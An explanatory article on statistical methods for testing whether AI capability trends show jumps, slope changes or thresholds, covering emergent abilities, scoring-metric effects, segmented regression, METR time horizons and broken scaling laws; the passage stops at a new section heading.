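# Testing for discontinuities and thresholds in AI capability trends

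## What counts as a jump, a bend or a threshold

Researchers track the capabilities of artificial intelligence by plotting test scores against a model's size, the computing power used to train it, or its release date. A model here is nearly always a large language model, a system that learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment. Most of these plots rise, but researchers disagree about whether they rise steadily, leap at one point, bend to a faster rate, or stay flat until models reach some critical size. The methods for checking these claims about a trend's shape come largely from statistics and econometrics, where researchers debated breaks in economic and medical data long before language models existed.

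The current dispute began over whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of reports of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and not predictable by extrapolation. Since 2023, critics have disputed that these abilities appear suddenly, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A later argument concerned whether and when progress sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) suggested that frontier progress may have sped up since 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, dated a near doubling of the rate of progress to April 2024.

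### Scaling curves and progress trends

A scaling curve compares models of one family, which a developer has trained in much the same way at different sizes. Its horizontal axis shows the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Its vertical axis shows either a task score or the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Loss and task scores can behave very differently in the same models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes loss falling along a smooth power law over several orders of magnitude. It also reports that models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The paper compares this contrast to the weather, where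 single days vary far more than seasonal averages. Scores like these suggest a threshold, meaning a value of size, compute or loss that models must reach before a capability rises above roughly chance level.

A progress trend plots the best models of each moment by release date, whoever built them and by whatever method. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, can show how this differs from a scaling curve. Meta released four LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, ranging in size from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, they score about 96, 100, 107 and 110, in order of size. Plotted against size, these scores form a small scaling curve, but plotted against release date they all fall on one day. A progress trend that keeps only record-holders leaves out all four models, because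 OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released a year earlier, scores higher in Epoch AI's extended data.

In a trend plotted against time, the date stands in for growing compute, better algorithms, better data and new training methods, whose effects are hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale, so some of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have been steady growth in compute, though the paper's estimate rests on extrapolation.

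Evidence about one kind of curve therefore does not establish the shape of the other. Every family of models could have a smooth scaling curve while the progress trend jumps, because a developer found a new training method or multiplied its compute in a single release. Conversely, the progress trend could be smooth even if each of several hundred tasks had a sharp threshold, provided the thresholds lie at different model sizes and the index averages over the tasks. Thresholds can also move. Wei and colleagues note that better training data may bring out the same ability in a smaller model.

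### Four shapes

The invented scores below come from eight successive releases. Every series starts at 10 and ends at 32.

| Shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Steep S-curve | 10 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 25 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Steady acceleration | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 32 |

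In the level jump, scores rise by 2 a release, gain 10 at the fifth, and then rise by 2 again. In the slope change, the gain per release goes from 2 to 4 and stays there. The S-curve rises fastest in the middle, but a single smooth formula generates all eight values, with no change of rule at any release. The same is true of steady acceleration, where each score is about 18% above the one before.

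Statisticians separate a level jump from a slope change with segmented regression. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses from school closures, gives the standard equation:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 T X_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here $T$ is time counted from the break, $X_t$ is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and $\epsilon_t$ is noise. The old rate of progress is $\beta_1$, the sudden step is $\beta_2$ and the change in rate is $\beta_3$. In the level-jump series $\beta_2$ is 8 and $\beta_3$ is 0; in the slope-change series $\beta_2$ is 0 and $\beta_3$ is 2. The equation needs at least two observations on each side of the break, and it assumes the date of the break is known. That date was known for the school closures, but in AI it is usually part of what people disagree about.

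The size of a jump means little unless it is compared with the previous rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which examined 38 historical technology trends, therefore measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. It called a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more a large discontinuity. Measured the same way, the fifth release in the level-jump series brings four extra releases' worth of progress. If a technology stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend line in one step, that step is not a discontinuity under this rule.

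### Log scales and doubling times

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. A quantity that doubles at a constant pace therefore forms a straight line instead of the upward curve it makes on a linear scale. Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation non-profit METR, use this scale for the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or about 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, one every 193 days. A regression line through the logarithms of all the frontier models' horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

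What counts as a bend depends on the scale. On a log axis, the steadily accelerating series from the table becomes a straight line with a doubling time of about 4.2 releases. For time horizons, then, "accelerating" normally means that the doubling time is shrinking. A log axis isn't neutral either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

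### Six scores that fit every shape

The four shapes are easy to tell apart in clean data but harder to tell apart in real scores, which are few and noisy. Suppose six releases score 10, 13, 14, 20, 24 and 26, with a typical measurement error of 2 points. The table compares these scores with one curve of each shape and extends each curve to the ninth release.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Forecast for 9 |
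|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 10 | 13 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 26 | |
| Level jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 31 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 39 |
| S-curve | 10.3 | 11.4 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 25.1 | 26.5 | 27 |
| Steady acceleration | 11 | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 27.4 | 47 |

Every curve comes within less than 2 points of every score, but the forecasts range from 27 to 47. A straight line fits nearly as well, with a worst miss of 2.1 points. When explaining its methods, AI Impacts (2019) drew the practical lesson that if the data are sparse or follow no consistent curve, a new point off the best-guess line should not be surprising.

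Scaling curves have the same problem. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models spread across many orders of magnitude, a smooth but fast-rising S-curve can look like a discontinuity. There may be no model in the range where the score climbs.

S-curves cause the most trouble in forecasting. The most common one, the logistic curve, obeys $y' = k(1 - y/L)\,y$, where $k$ is the growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. While $y$ is far below $L$, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential, so early scores give plenty of information about $k$ but hardly any about $L$. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves that coincide until they reach half their ceiling, so no amount of noise-free data from below that point could separate them. They also observe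 that people who fit S-curves to unfinished trends tend to place the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, close to the present.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, a series that METR reads as exponential. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They fitted the horizons on a linear scale, which gives most of the weight to the last few, longest horizons. They offer the curve as a plausible alternative and say that data alone cannot rule out either reading. METR objects, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the series shows no slowdown so far, and that fitting a logistic curve using only data from its left side lets tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

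### What a test can report

A residual is the gap between a measured score and the value on the fitted curve. Tests for breaks check whether the residuals look like noise or leave a pattern that a different curve would remove. They start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing changed, which here usually means one straight line throughout. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. Kwa and colleagues found o3 above their long-run trend with p = 0.006, so if the old trend still held, a departure at least that large would turn up about six times in a thousand. People often misread this as a 0.6% probability that the trend is unchanged. A small p-value also doesn't show what kind of change occurred, because a level jump, a slope change or a shrinking doubling time would each produce a high point.

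A false positive occurs when a test reports a break that isn't there. Analysts commonly accept a false positive rate of 5% per test, but the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. At that rate, testing twenty independent trends with no breaks gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

Power is the probability that a test detects a break that exists, and it is low for short series. Suppose the 5-point jump in the six-score example is measured with an error of 2 points (one standard deviation), and the analyst knows both the date of the jump and the size of the error. Even with this knowledge, which makes detection easier, a test at the 5% level finds the jump only 31% of the time with three scores on each side. That rises to 57% with six on each side and 86% with twelve. A result of "no significant break" from half a dozen models is therefore weak evidence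 of a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this caution about WeirdML V2, the only one of four measures on which it found no acceleration, because only about a year of the WeirdML data came before the models that might have caused a break.

### Why the shape matters

Forecasts that extrapolate these trends depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, a forecaster started from a best measured horizon of about five hours. At the long-run doubling time, that would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster was unsure whether progress had sped up and raised the median guess to 24 hours, but soon judged it too low. Over 400 days, five hours grows to about 19 hours if the doubling time is 207 days and to about 64 hours if it is 109 days, METR's estimate for the period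 since 2024 on its original tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger task set and revised that estimate to 89 days, which would give about 113 hours.

Safety policy also relies on these curves. Kwa and colleagues note that many frontier developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. Suppose a developer must have stronger safeguards in place once a model scores 38 on the invented scale of the six-score example. The developer would reach that score at the eighth release under steady acceleration, at the ninth under the slope change, at the thirteenth under the level jump, and never under the S-curve.

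The commitments would also fail in different ways. A level jump can take a model past the trigger when no earlier score was near it, but it moves the later schedule forward by a fixed amount, so one correction is enough. After a slope change, a plan based on the old rate falls further behind with every release until someone re-estimates the rate. Under steady acceleration, re-estimating helps only briefly, because each new straight-line estimate is soon too slow. On an S-curve, a developer that extrapolates from the steep middle prepares for capability levels that models never reach, and extrapolating from the flat beginning leaves it almost no time to prepare.

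## Scoring rules that create or hide a jump

To plot a capability curve, researchers choose a scoring rule that turns each model's answers into a number. A different rule can change the shape of the curve even when the answers stay the same. This is a particular problem for claims of emergent abilities.

Several of Wei and colleagues' examples come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced set of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until about 10²³ (68 billion). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model stayed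 at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

The arithmetic problems use exact match, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer. MMLU gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option above all the others. Wei and colleagues warned that exact match may make steady improvement look like emergence, but they considered this an incomplete explanation at best. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric was probably responsible for all apparent emergence.

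### From token accuracy to exact match

A model writes its answer in tokens, which can be words, word fragments or digits. Schaeffer and colleagues begin with a family of models whose loss per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. That probability is therefore $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1. Under exact match, an answer of $L$ tokens earns credit only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of this is

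$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is $L(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises. For a ten-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

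Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors but adds 80 points.

At least under this power law, longer answers shift the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper, because multiplying $L$ by ten has the same effect as dividing $N$ by a fixed factor. When answers are short, the flat foot of the curve lies below the smallest model tested, and only the gentle upper part is visible. Longer answers bring the foot and the steep middle into the tested range.

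Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3 addition scores rose from below 1% to 8% and then 80%. If a correct sum required getting three independent digits right, the accuracy per digit would have risen from below 22% to 43% and then 93%. By this rough check, the rise is still fast, but it no longer starts near zero, and the last step is roughly a doubling instead of a tenfold increase.

### Success rates too small for the test

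Exact match makes small models' success rates tiny, and a short test can't distinguish a tiny rate from zero. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, as in the first row of the table, it will fail every question on a 100-question test about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). An analyst would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one success. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so a model family could improve thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%, and still score zero at every size.

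Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, except that the floor is the score expected from guessing rather than zero. Wei and colleagues note that one of their BIG-bench tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions. On a four-option test of that length, the score from random guessing has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, enough to hide a real gain of 5 points over chance.

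Developers can also let a model try each question $k$ times and count it as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, a metric called pass-at-k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $a$, the chance of solving the question is $1-(1-a)^k$, so a success rate of 0.1% per attempt becomes 63% over 1,000 attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits scaling laws to this metric, using pretraining compute among other predictors. Pass-at-k makes small success rates visible, but it also moves the steep part of the curve towards smaller models, so the size at which an ability "appears" depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

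### Changing the metric on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed flat and then rose sharply as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On this measure, the models improved gradually with size.

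With more test questions, all four models beat chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. This is good evidence that the small models scored zero partly because the original tests had too few questions. The evidence that accuracy rises smoothly with model size is weaker, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A real jump somewhere between those two sizes would produce the same four points.

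Other developers had not opened their models to outside queries, so the second study used published BIG-bench results. For each combination of task, metric and model family, the researchers computed an emergence score, which is the difference between the highest and lowest results divided by the median change in result between neighbouring model sizes. The score is large when one or two steps in model size account for most of the rise. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Only four metrics appeared in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

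The significance of the 92% depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If 92% of all its tasks used them, jumps would be no more common under them than under other metrics. In a more direct test that avoids this problem, the researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump in multiple-choice grade. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

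On three BIG-bench tasks that require written answers, however, Wei and colleagues had found a jump under every metric that BIG-bench supplied, including several that give partial credit for overlap with the correct text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial-credit metrics can also be harsh. One of them, ROUGE-L-Sum, combines matches from several reference answers, which favours models that make few errors. In their simulations, the score dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. Partial credit is therefore a poor guide to whether a metric distorts a trend, and an analyst has to work out or simulate how the score responds to the underlying error rate.

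In the third study, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, that share rose sharply at a certain network size. They produced similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that the published jumps in language models arose this way. The researchers say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

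### Errors that cluster

The formula $p^L$ assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and equally likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true, but they use the formula because its curves resemble the published ones. Without independence, one can infer very little about exact match from per-token accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right in ten-token answers. The formula gives an exact-match score of 0.35, but the actual score would be 0 if every answer contained exactly one error, and 0.9 if one answer in ten were wrong throughout and the rest were perfect.

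Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied how errors accumulate in practice by giving three reasoning models eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list or applying a simple formula repeatedly. They varied the length of the task across about 200,000 prompts. A constant, independent error rate per token did not fit the results well. They propose instead that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens when the model produces the next one, and that the answer goes wrong once the total error crosses a threshold.

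Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model might plausibly err. When $q = 2$, it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. To see the difference, set both formulas to give 90% accuracy at length 10. At length 20, independent errors give 81% and this formula gives 44%. At length 40, the figures are 66% and 13%. The formula fitted most of the tasks closely, though it deviated systematically on some and failed completely on one.

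Raju and Netrapalli varied task length rather than model size, so they did not measure a scaling curve. In their formula, however, accuracy on a long task also stays near zero and then climbs as the noise rate steadily falls. Smooth improvement can therefore look like a jump even when errors are not independent. The exact numbers in the table hold only if errors are independent, and converting per-token accuracy into an exact-match score requires knowing how the errors cluster.

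### When only a complete answer will do

Boaz Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, published on Windows on Theory, compares emergence to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. If individual jumps vary with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the success rate is 2% for an athlete who averages 90 centimetres, 50% at 100 and 98% at 110. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a benchmark measures the probability that a continuous score $Z_s$, for a model at scale $s$, exceeds some threshold $\tau$.

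The same rule can hide a jump. If the athlete's average rose overnight from 60 to 85 centimetres, the success rate would stay at about 0.1% or less. A rise from 120 to 160 centimetres would not show either, because the athlete already clears the hurdle nearly every time at 120. A flat stretch on a pass-or-fail test is therefore weak evidence that a capability has stopped improving.

Although many jumps disappear under a softer metric, Barak does not think all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a series of steps, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Users of such tasks care about the probability of getting every step right. For example, a payment doesn't arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong, even though the edit distance is small. For someone who needs the whole answer to be correct, the rise in exact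 match from 0.35 to 0.90 in the table is a large practical change, and the 9-point rise in per-token accuracy understates it.

Softer metrics have quirks too. In edit distance, for example, 1,235 and 9,234 are both one substitution away from a correct sum of 1,234, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000. A smooth curve in edit distance shows that answers increasingly resemble the correct ones, but it doesn't show that the model is getting steadily better at addition.

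### Smooth afterwards, hard to predict beforehand

Forecasting a jump is harder than finding a smooth metric after the jump has happened. A forecaster has to choose the metric in advance, extrapolate it to larger models, and convert the result into the score that matters. The conversion can magnify small errors. In the ten-token example, if the forecast per-token accuracy is 0.90 and the error is up to 0.02 in either direction, the exact-match score could be anywhere between 28% and 43%. These difficulties complicate Schaeffer's reassuring conclusion about artificial general intelligence in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the paper: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

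Wei and colleagues had already checked whether loss gives advance warning of a jump by plotting it for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA showed one. In all six, loss improved across the model sizes where the ordinary score stayed near chance, so the small models were getting better in a way the score didn't measure. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where the score rose sharply. The researchers found no straightforward way to predict that size from the earlier points.

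A forecaster could choose a metric that multiplies the success rates of a complex task's component skills, but Barak objects that often nobody knows what the components are until a model has solved the task. The Windows on Theory essay concludes that even with a precise forecast of a model's loss, we may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model with a tenth of the compute can solve.

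Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty, because forecasting accuracy requires predicting the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced this difficulty using five model families and twelve benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts 0.5 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

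The researchers measured how closely scores on individual questions followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed to 1, and it fell further when they scored by accuracy. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out shifts between wrong options, because a shift matters only if some wrong option comes close to overtaking the correct one.

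The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, even though it is continuous and had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper. This weakens the case that jumps can be predicted, because a metric can smooth a curve in retrospect and still be a poor basis for forecasting.

### Continuous metrics since 2025

Later studies have tested such forecasts on more tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). The others included tasks with sudden rises, declining scores, noisy results or no trend. The patterns also depended on experimental details. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell with scale in one research group's models but improved smoothly in another's. The two groups' experiments differed in the number of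 answer choices, among other things.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted a simple formula to accuracy $Q$ as a function of training compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is positive. Taking logarithms in the exact-match derivation gives the same form, $-\log(\text{exact match}) = L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}$, with model size in place of compute. The formula also fitted multiple-choice tests, after a correction for guessing, even though the derivation doesn't apply to them. So a good fit is not evidence that independent token errors explain the curve.

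The Apple team used a formula to predict accuracy directly for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit it. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average across twelve benchmarks. The team also tried forecasting the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes smoothly, and then converting it to accuracy. This two-stage method had more than three times the relative error of the direct formula, because the conversion amplified errors in the forecast.

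These results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss, whereas the Apple formula can follow an S-shaped curve. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they report that forecasts from below a task-specific level of compute are unreliable. Their method works well once a score has begun to rise, but it is much less useful for predicting when a score still at chance will start to rise.

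Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, address this harder case. They give a model an expert's written solution (in their reasoning tests, the expert is a stronger AI model) and measure how well the model predicts each token, for example by checking whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps in a written solution, so these measures can improve while the test score stays at zero.

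On six hard reasoning benchmarks, a combination of such measures ranked 18 models in nearly the same order as their real scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36. The researchers chose the combination using other benchmarks, without using the results it had to predict. When they forecast accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold range of compute, their measures roughly halved the error of existing methods. But no single measure worked well everywhere, and the best one chosen in advance reached a rank correlation of only 0.54, so a forecaster who relies on one smooth metric can easily pick the wrong one.

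Continuous metrics have not removed every jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), MMLU performance measured by the Brier score still improved sharply once training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting points still fell into separate clusters under a continuous version of exact match.

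## Tests for thresholds as models grow

Some jumps in capability remain when the metric changes. They may mark thresholds in model size, compute or loss, but with only a few models, a steep smooth curve looks much like a kink. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two using summary statistics, fitted curves with explicit breaks, and experiments that repeat the training or try to move the threshold.

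### Linearity and breakthroughness

BIG-bench's developers introduced two statistics for sorting tasks by the shape of their scaling curves. Linearity, $L$, is high when scores rise in even steps. Breakthroughness, $B$, is high when one or two steps account for most of the rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the formulas for scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in order of model size:

$$L = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad B = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

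Here $I(y)$ is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest.

Suppose five models score 1, 2, 1, 3 and 60. The range is 59 and the steps between scores are 1, −1, 2 and 57. The squared steps are 1, 1, 4 and 3,249, with a mean of about 814 and a median of 2.5. Dividing the range by the square root of the mean (28.5) gives a linearity of about 2.1, and dividing it by the square root of the median (1.58) gives a breakthroughness of about 37. Five evenly spaced scores in a straight line would give 4 on both measures, because every step would be a quarter of the range.

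Breakthroughness can't be computed for the clearest jumps. If the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60, three of the four steps are zero, so the median is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the fourth model scores 1 instead, breakthroughness is about 85. Noise in the weak models' scores also lowers breakthroughness. Scores of 1, 5, 1, 6 and 60 give only 13, although the last step is nearly as large as before. A longer test, which measures weak models more precisely, can therefore raise the breakthroughness of the same model family.

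Both statistics also ignore the distances between model sizes. Suppose scores rise by exactly 2 points with every doubling in size, and a developer trains models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 256 billion parameters. The steps between scores are 2, 2, 2 and 10 points, so breakthroughness is 8, twice what it would be if each of the five models were double the size of the last. Neither statistic comes with a null distribution. To find out whether 37 is surprising, an analyst would have to simulate smooth curves with the same sizes and noise, and count how often they produce a value that high. The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used is nearly the same as breakthroughness, so it has the same weaknesses.

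### Curves with a break built in

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, modelled the whole curve instead. Their formula joins several power laws, each of which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,S_1(x)\,S_2(x)\cdots S_n(x), \qquad S_i(x) = \left[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right]^{-c_i f_i}$$

Here, $x$ is the quantity that grows, such as parameters, compute or training examples, $y$ is the performance measure, often an error rate, and $n$ is the number of breaks. Each factor $S_i$ changes the slope at one break.

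| Constant | Role |
|---|---|
| $a$ | Limit that $y$ approaches as $x$ grows |
| $b$ | Height of the curve |
| $c_0$ | Slope of the first segment |
| $d_i$ | Position of break $i$ |
| $c_i$ | Change in slope at break $i$ |
| $f_i$ | Width of break $i$ (smaller means sharper) |

The sharpness constant $f_i$ separates a bend from a kink. With one break and $a = 0$, the slope on logarithmic axes is

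$$-c_0 - c_1\,\frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad u = \left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}$$

The fraction is close to 0 well below the break and close to 1 well above it. It climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 as $x$ grows by a factor of $81^{f_1}$. If $f_1$ is 1, most of the slope change is spread over an 81-fold increase in $x$, and the curve bends gently. If $f_1$ is 0.1, a 55% increase is enough, and the curve has a kink. When neighbouring models differ fourfold in size, that whole transition can fall between two of them, so the data can't show how sharp it is.

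Each break in the formula changes the curve's slope. The curve is continuous, so it needs two sharp breaks close together to approximate a jump in level, one where a steep segment starts and one where it ends.

The same algebra shows why nobody can estimate a sharp break that lies beyond the data. If $c_1 = 2$ and $f_1 = 1$, a model at half the break's position already has an error 56% below the first power law, so the break is easy to detect from smaller models. If $f_1$ is 0.1 instead, the difference is 0.02%, far less than the noise in an ordinary benchmark. Breaks with very different positions and steepness would have equally small effects on the available data, so an analyst couldn't distinguish any of them from no break.

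Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found that the performance curve steepened at around 415 training examples. To extrapolate the curve, they needed results from runs with at least 720 examples, even though they averaged more than 1,000 runs per point to reduce noise. In a simulation without noise, they still needed points from at least 415 examples.

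The broken law extrapolated better than all four simpler formulas on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. Those tests mostly involve breaks within or close to the fitted range, so they provide little evidence about breaks far beyond it. With enough breaks, the formula can also fit any smooth curve. It requires six constants for one break and nine for two. For GPT-3, which has eight published sizes, the researchers fitted the formula to the seven smallest and predicted the results for the largest. This worked on some tasks, but on many others seven sizes were too few because results varied so much between training runs.

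A hinge has fewer constants. It stays flat at the chance score up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. But a hinge fit can produce a threshold where none exists. For example, a hinge fitted to the squares of 0 to 4 (0, 1, 4, 9 and 16) has a threshold at about 1.5 and explains more than 99% of the variance. A good hinge fit is therefore weak evidence of a threshold unless a smooth curve fits clearly worse.

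Most fitting methods also return a single best curve, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out, but a forecaster needs the range of break positions that fit the data. The word "broken" doesn't always imply a threshold. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses it for a loss curve of the form $a + bC^{-c} + eC^{-f}$, where $C$ is compute. If all the constants are positive, this curve can only flatten on logarithmic axes as compute grows, so it can describe a slowdown but not a sudden takeoff.

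### Thresholds in loss

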